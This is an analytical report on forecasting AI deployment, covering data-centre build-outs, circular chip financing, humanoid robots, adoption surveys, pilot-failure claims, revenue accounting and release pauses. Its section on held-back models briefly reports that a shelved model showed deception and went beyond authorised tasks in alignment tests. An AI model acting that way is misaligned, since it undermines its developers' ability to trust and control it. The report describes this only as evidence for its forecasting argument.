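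Year-ahead forecasts based on satellite tracking can also be wrong. GlobeSt reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. Epoch AI's list from November or later gives 676 MW of IT power, or at most about 950 MW with cooling. Meta may be late, or Epoch AI may have revised its view of the site.

Local opposition has become a more common cause of failure. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. The two figures can't be added or compared, since one includes delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition mostly stops projects that existed only on paper. They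 also record at least 12 states with bills to freeze construction, so the past failure rate may understate the risk to projects announced now.

Once a data centre opens, customers fill it. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026. Oracle reported 97.9% utilisation of its AI chips. It renewed or resold expiring contracts, mostly for chips at least four years old, at prices 20% higher. American electric car factories, by comparison, could make far more cars than customers bought. These figures show that companies rent the space and the chips, but not how they use them. A company that rents chips for training has not yet found users.

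### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the demand for chips comes from companies that the chip makers fund. Under its letter of intent, Nvidia would have given OpenAI money as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In October 2025, the rival chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI can acquire the shares in stages as it installs up to 6 GW of AMD chips and AMD's share price rises. Nvidia has invested in the cloud company CoreWeave, a large buyer of its chips, and agreed to pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. SoftBank is a major shareholder in OpenAI and, through SB Energy, its future landlord.

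Critics call these deals circular because the supplier's money returns to it as sales. An invented example shows the effect on the order's value as evidence. A supplier sells $10 billion of chips that cost it $2.5 billion to make, and it invests $4 billion in the customer:

supplier's cash = 10 − 2.5 − 4 = $3.5 billion

The supplier comes out ahead even if its shares in the customer become worthless, because at that profit margin it could invest up to $7.5 billion before losing money. Its investment is therefore weak evidence that it expects the customer to succeed. The order is weaker evidence too, since the customer risks only $6 billion of other people's money on a $10 billion purchase. The investment, the order and the supplier's rising revenue all come from one transaction, so a forecaster who counts them as three good signs overstates the evidence.

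Telecommunications companies went through this around 2000, when the equipment maker Lucent lent money to young network operators to buy its equipment. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001, and Lucent's reported orders turned out to have overstated what operators could afford.

Defenders can reasonably reply that chips are scarce. If the supplier could have sold the chips to another customer for the full $10 billion, the $4 billion is a real cost, and spending it on a customer likely to fail would be foolish. Oracle's renewals and the low vacancy rate support this argument for now. Nvidia also told analysts in November 2025 that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it funded earned most of their income from others. Deals that pay out only as the customer installs equipment at least cannot support an order that never becomes a working site.

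Oracle's newer contracts partly answer the objection, because customers pay in advance or bring their own chips. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of these contracts in one quarter without needing extra capital. Customers who prepay put money at risk, although they may have raised it from a chip maker.

This defence of circular funding holds only while chips stay scarce. If demand falls, the supplier loses its other buyers at the same time as the customers it funds run out of money, and the orders fail together. Circular funding is therefore a small problem for a forecast of capacity opening in 2027, because the largest technology companies are paying for most of that capacity. It is a larger problem for forecasts based on contracts that run into the 2030s and depend on a few AI companies.

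### Humanoid robots

Makers of humanoid robots, which would extend AI to physical work, are still setting targets and taking small orders. In January 2025, Elon Musk said that Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year and that he was confident several thousand would be doing useful work by the end of it. A year later, he said that the robots were not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

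At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he now expects a useful Optimus to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla is preparing a production line in Fremont, California, designed to make up to a million robots a year in the long run. The company has not opened orders or set a price, and it reports no revenue from Optimus.

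The factory is the strongest of these commitments, but its capacity only sets an upper limit on production, as with Tesla's Cybercab plant. Musk said that increasing production would be far harder than designing the robot, because almost every component is new. A million robots would need many millions of precision gears, and he named no suppliers for them. Large orders for those parts would be better evidence of the timing than the line's capacity.

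Other makers have orders, but most are weak commitments. In October 2025, the start-up 1X began taking reservations for its $20,000 household robot, NEO, with a refundable deposit of $200. It then agreed to make up to 10,000 robots available by 2030, with no minimum, to companies owned by the investment firm EQT. The Chinese maker UBTech reported firmer orders, worth more than 1.3 billion yuan in 2025. But several of the largest came from centres where robots practise tasks to generate training data, so those orders don't show that factories have found work for the robots.

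Shipments also overstate the number of humanoids at work. Unitree, another Chinese company, shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, mostly to researchers, universities and consumers. In one of the better-documented factory trials, robots from the start-up Figure loaded metal parts at BMW's South Carolina plant for 11 months. Figure reported about 1,250 hours of running time, less than a full-time employee works in a year.

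## AI in use: release decisions, trials, contracts and revenue

Once an AI company has enough computing capacity, people can start using its models almost at once, because they already own the phones and computers they need. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and 100 million people had used it within two months. Most of them were trying it out and risked very little. A hospital that lets software decide which patients to treat first risks lives and lawsuits, so it may take years to adopt such software, however good it is.

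User counts measure only how many people have started using a product. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares how long AI assistants and social apps took to reach a billion users.

| Product | Months from launch to a billion users | Users counted |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 20 | Monthly |
| Google's Gemini | About 41 | Monthly |
| ChatGPT | About 44 | Weekly |
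| TikTok | 49 | Monthly |
| Instagram | 92 | Monthly |
| Facebook | 103 | Monthly |

ChatGPT's count is stricter than the others because it leaves out people who use it only once or twice a month. Meta and Google reached that level sooner by adding their assistants to products that billions of people already used, such as WhatsApp and Android phones. Companies' own counts can also be too high. In May 2026, Google reported 900 million monthly Gemini users, while the app-data firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

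OpenAI aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users as AI rivalry*, but did not pass that number until August 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives 900 million for late February, so OpenAI was probably at least a tenth short at its deadline. That miss was small compared with those for Ford's electric pickups and Tesla's robotaxis. OpenAI was extending existing growth and needed no regulator's approval to add users.

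### The case for slow diffusion

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known case for slow diffusion, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute called *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages: researchers invent new methods, such as better language models; companies build products from them; people and firms adopt the products and learn to use them; and organisations, laws and habits change in response. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the later ones.

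"AI as Normal Technology" first cites a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make consequential decisions about people by predicting how they will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques, largely because nobody can foresee all the ways a complex model might fail. For example, the health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

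The second piece of evidence is how little people use AI at work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

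*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives figures on how people use the AI already available to them. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Surveys found that a majority of American doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

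The thinking-model figure is weaker evidence of slow human adaptation than it looks, because part of the delay came from an awkward menu for choosing models. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, determined automatically when to think at length, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models then rose dramatically. OpenAI removed that barrier with one release, but it could not have changed malpractice law or a hospital's procedures in the same way. Forecasts therefore depend on which kind of barrier is holding back a given use.

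Their argument also implies that news of a better model is poor evidence about AI's economic effects over the next few years, because capability is not what limits those effects. They told readers not to take GPT-5's lukewarm reception as support for their view, and not to abandon it after the next breakthrough.

### The case for speed

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* likewise argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* reported in late 2025 that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools at least once.

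Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that roughly one person in six worldwide uses generative AI, with rates of 24.7% among working-age people in richer countries and 14.1% in poorer ones. Stanford's 53% must therefore reflect a narrower population or a looser definition of use.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons make AI adoption look faster than it is. A chatbot is free to try, whereas a personal computer was expensive, and many people who try a chatbot hardly use it. They also point out that a popular chart compares ChatGPT's growth in its first two months with that of social networks, which are useless until one's friends join, and Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. ChatGPT took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, which they took as a sign that the people curious about it had already tried it.

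Later events have contradicted them on that last point, and ChatGPT did not turn out to be a fad. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, about six times as many as when they thought growth had slowed. The counts are not fully comparable, because the latest one appears to include OpenAI's other products, but that difference alone can't explain a sixfold rise.

A more serious objection is that AI may not spread as slowly as electricity did. Factory owners had to tear out machinery and rebuild, whereas an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks without supervision, can work through the software a firm already has. It might even do some of the reorganising. If so, the slowest of the four stages could become much faster as agents improve. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the remaining limits, such as regulation and knowledge that nobody has written down,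 lie outside the AI system, so better design can't remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the Stanford index found firms' use of agents still in single digits in nearly every business function. By contrast, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that within the company, agents running on its coding tool, Codex, produce 99.8% of the text its models generate each week. This shows how far use can go at a firm whose staff built the tool, but it greatly overstates the share of tasks that agents do, because an agent may write hundreds of pages while working on a job that a chatbot user would describe in a line.

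OpenAI also reports that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Individual users may be sending more messages, but if OpenAI counted only those who stayed, the average would rise even without any change in habits, because light users are the most likely to leave.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. That may be right, but it doesn't count against their view that the change will be slow. Some of their critics agree with them about the speed. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in May 2026 that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI is affecting jobs slowly, citing ordinary economic growth and unemployment below 5%, although he thought AI's dangers justified much stronger government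 action.

Surveys of firms disagree even more widely than surveys of people.

| Who was counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| All American firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia | About 70% |
| Organisations in the Stanford index | 88% |

The first two figures come from Haltiwanger and Pande, who used a US Census Bureau survey. The third comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed almost 6,000 executives. Most American firms are tiny, and a three-person plumbing business counts as much as a bank in an unweighted figure. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, Haltiwanger and Pande found that 50% to 60% used AI.

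All of these figures count any firm that uses AI, however little. Haltiwanger and Pande found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov and colleagues found that over two-thirds of top executives used it regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. That is about 4% of a 40-hour week, close to the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted for all American work in 2024. AI has spread very quickly across firms but slowly into the working day, so a forecast of its adoption could be judged right or wrong unless the forecaster specifies which of the two is being forecast.

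### Firms' predictions of their own use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels compared the share expecting to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. On average, predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

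Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they expected. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using it to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Then, for a short period, adoption exceeded expectations. By the end of 2025, expectations were close to the outcome. Over 20% of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match in the first half of 2025, when about 9% of firms planned at the start of the year to use AI and about that share did by the end of June.

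An average error of 2 percentage points is less impressive when few firms use AI. Suppose that 4% of firms used it in 2023, and that firms expected this share to grow by 25%, to 5%, but it grew by only 14%, to about 4.6%. The prediction would be off by less than half a percentage point, yet firms would have expected almost twice the growth they got.

Firms' expectations were more accurate in the latest results. Haltiwanger and Pande found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year and that 22% expected to within six months. The firms' forecast missed the later figure by less than 1 point, while assuming no change would have missed it by more than 3. Simple extrapolation would have done about as well as the firms, however. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use ranged from 17% to 20% between December and May and expected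 use from 20% to 23%, so firms consistently predicted a rise of about three points.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share of businesses reporting use almost doubled as a result. Predictions made under the old wording are not comparable with use reported under the new one, so there are few observations from the period when predictions were accurate. Highfill and Samuels say that businesses may be learning to judge their needs but that confirming this will take a longer series.

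Even when predicted and actual totals match, they reveal little about any single firm. If 18 firms in 100 use AI and four more plan to, the prediction of 22 will be correct even if those four drop their plans and four others start instead. Surveys of investment plans have the same limit. Some industries also remain hard to predict. In late 2025, firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their AI use would grow.

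Even so, firms' forecasts of their own AI use have been far more accurate than the forecasts of hydrogen developers or carmakers. This is probably because a firm that intends to use a chatbot can buy it the same day, without a permit or a pipeline, and has nothing to gain from exaggerating to the Census Bureau. The survey covers only the next six months, so it gives no evidence about use in 2030.

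Firms were much worse at predicting what AI would do for them. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018, before generative AI, with later production data for their industries. In industries where adopters wanted to expand their range of goods or services, productivity grew relatively faster. In industries where they wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly. The data cover whole industries, so they could easily miss an effect among the few firms that had adopted AI. Still, a firm's plan to replace staff with AI is not yet evidence that it can do so, even though a plan to use AI is decent evidence that the firm will use it.

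### Trials and the 95% claim

In August 2025, news spread that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, a figure from *The GenAI Divide*, a July report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes stock traders treating the report as a judgment on AI as a whole, which went beyond the research findings.

News outlets described the finding in at least three ways. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) reports that 95% of organisations saw no return, and also quotes the report's statement that 5% of integrated pilots were extracting millions in value. OODA Loop's *95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing* reports that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth. The first figure is a share of organisations and the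 other two are shares of pilots, so they are not interchangeable. The "millions" threshold is also high. A tool that saved a legal department $200,000 a year would not meet it, and the saving might never be visible in the company's accounts.

The researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and analysed 300 public AI deployments. None of these samples is a fixed list of trials followed from start to finish, the method that made the hydrogen figures trustworthy. If the 5% refers to the 300 deployments, it rests on about 15 cases. BigDATAwire criticises the report for barely explaining how the 5% was calculated, and for counting pilots as failures if they brought some benefit but no sustained profit.

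In the same report, trials with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools that companies built themselves about 33%. Even if every trial had been an in-house project, about a third would have come into use, so the share that never did cannot be 95%. The gap between the two groups may partly reflect difficulty, because a company tends to build its own tool when nobody sells one. Having a partner is still informative about deployment, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 if half of all trials had one.

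Newer surveys record what stage companies have reached. In January 2026, the National Association for Business Economics, whose members work largely for big employers, found that 48% of companies had AI in pilots or similar tests, 35% used it moderately in certain teams and 15% used it widely (WICPA, *Survey*, 2026). Half of the companies were therefore past the pilot stage, which sounds very different from a 95% failure rate.

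Both numbers could nevertheless be roughly right. If each trial has only a 5% chance of becoming routine and a company runs 14 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

A company counts as a user of AI after one success. Trials of AI software cost little compared with a fleet of driverless cars, so companies can afford many failures. A high failure rate per trial is therefore of little use in predicting how many companies will end up using AI. The number of trials each company runs, and the number it has paid to extend, would be more useful. The survey records where companies stood in a single month, so it can't be used to determine how many of the 48% will move on.

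### Revenue and contracts

Revenue should be better evidence of use than a count of trials, because customers stop paying for tools they don't use. But revenue figures can depend heavily on the accounting, as OpenAI's do. In September 2026, reports put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion.

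Part of the difference came from sales through partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays a cloud provider $10 to use an OpenAI model and the provider passes $3 on to OpenAI. OpenAI could count either $10 or $3 as sales. The higher total in the September reports counted partners' sales in full, as OpenAI's rival Anthropic does. Comparing that $70 billion with an earlier total that counted only OpenAI's share would have overstated growth by up to $20 billion.

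The broader count is closer to what customers spend on the technology, while the narrower one is closer to what OpenAI earns, so the broader count is not necessarily worse for forecasting deployment. A forecaster needs a series that uses the same count throughout.

Annualised revenue is also partly a projection. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI takes its income from current subscriptions and adds a yearly estimate of what customers will pay for metered use, based on recent data:

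annualised revenue = subscriptions at the current rate × 1 year + recent metered use × 1 year

If customers spent heavily on one large project in the month used for the estimate, the formula projects that level of spending over the whole year.

By this measure, OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Its revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. A forecast that extended that rate would have been badly wrong within two months, as with Waymo's rides in California.

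AI use can grow while revenue stays flat if prices fall or customers switch to cheaper models. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80%. This lowered Luna's price from a fifth of the price of Sol, the strongest version, to 4%. A customer who moved work from Sol to Luna could then buy 25 times as much computing for the same money. BNN Bloomberg also reports that many businesses were switching to cheaper models, including open-source Chinese ones. That use may add very little to the revenue of American AI companies.

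OpenAI's results also come from only one company, and as with Ford's targets for electric cars, one firm's disappointment is better evidence about the firm than about the technology. Landymore reports that OpenAI's customers had not increased their spending, and that insiders blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that monthly users of the mobile app for Claude, Anthropic's model, rose from 9 million to 157 million in the year to August 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a stock-market listing in November.

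Revenue per user is a rough gauge of how much people depend on a product. Dividing OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion by its 1.2 billion weekly users gives about $42 a year each, and some of that money comes from businesses, so most users evidently pay nothing. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, more than a quarter of its annualised revenue. The free service that most people use depends on investors, but the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI loses money on paying customers, because much of it presumably comes from research spending.

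Business contracts deserve more weight than free accounts but vary just as much in strength. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* counts 2.5 million business customers, up from the 2 million OpenAI reported in July. A bank paying for every employee and a shop with one subscription each count as one customer. A firm that can cancel each month has committed to very little, although its payment shows that someone wanted the product that month. A renewal is stronger evidence, since the buyer has seen what the tool can do. The industry's largest contracts, for cloud capacity, are mostly promises by AI companies to buy computing power, and they show what those companies expect to sell.

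### When a company holds a model back

An AI company usually decides for itself when to release a model, whereas a robotaxi operator must wait for a regulator's approval. The company's own safety tests take the place of a permit, and outsiders seldom see the results.

In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Journal, the problems included deception and going beyond authorised tasks. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company had paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters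 against misuse improved.

Both decisions were costly, which makes them more believable than most announcements. OpenAI gave up a product launch in the quarter its revenue stopped growing. Shelving the model may have contributed to the stall, because it left OpenAI without the new model it had planned for October, and GPT-6.2 arrived only in November. A company could cite safety to hide that a model would have sold badly, but that excuse would alarm customers and regulators about its other products. Anthropic's pause cost it less in the short run, since it had just raised $81 billion.

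OpenAI's customers got a successor about a month after the cancelled release date, so anyone forecasting AI use a year ahead could have ignored the episode. Anthropic gave a condition for resuming but no date, so its pause is harder to score and could last much longer. A company that pauses general release can still use the model itself or offer it to chosen customers, so the most capable systems may be in use in a few places long before the public can buy them.

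Forecasters will therefore underestimate the technology if they judge it by what is on sale, and will overestimate deployment if they assume that every capability shown in a laboratory will be on sale within months. For ordinary business use, the error should be small for a year or two, because companies still have plenty to do with models they can already buy. Nearly half of the companies in the January survey were still testing AI, and most American firms that use it have put it into only a few functions.

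Delaying a release matters more for uses that existing models can't handle, and for harmful ones. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption. A bank may need three years to rebuild its security around a new model, but a criminal could use the same model against the bank within days of its release. A company worried about such attacks has reason to hold a model back even though most of its customers would have been slow to use it.
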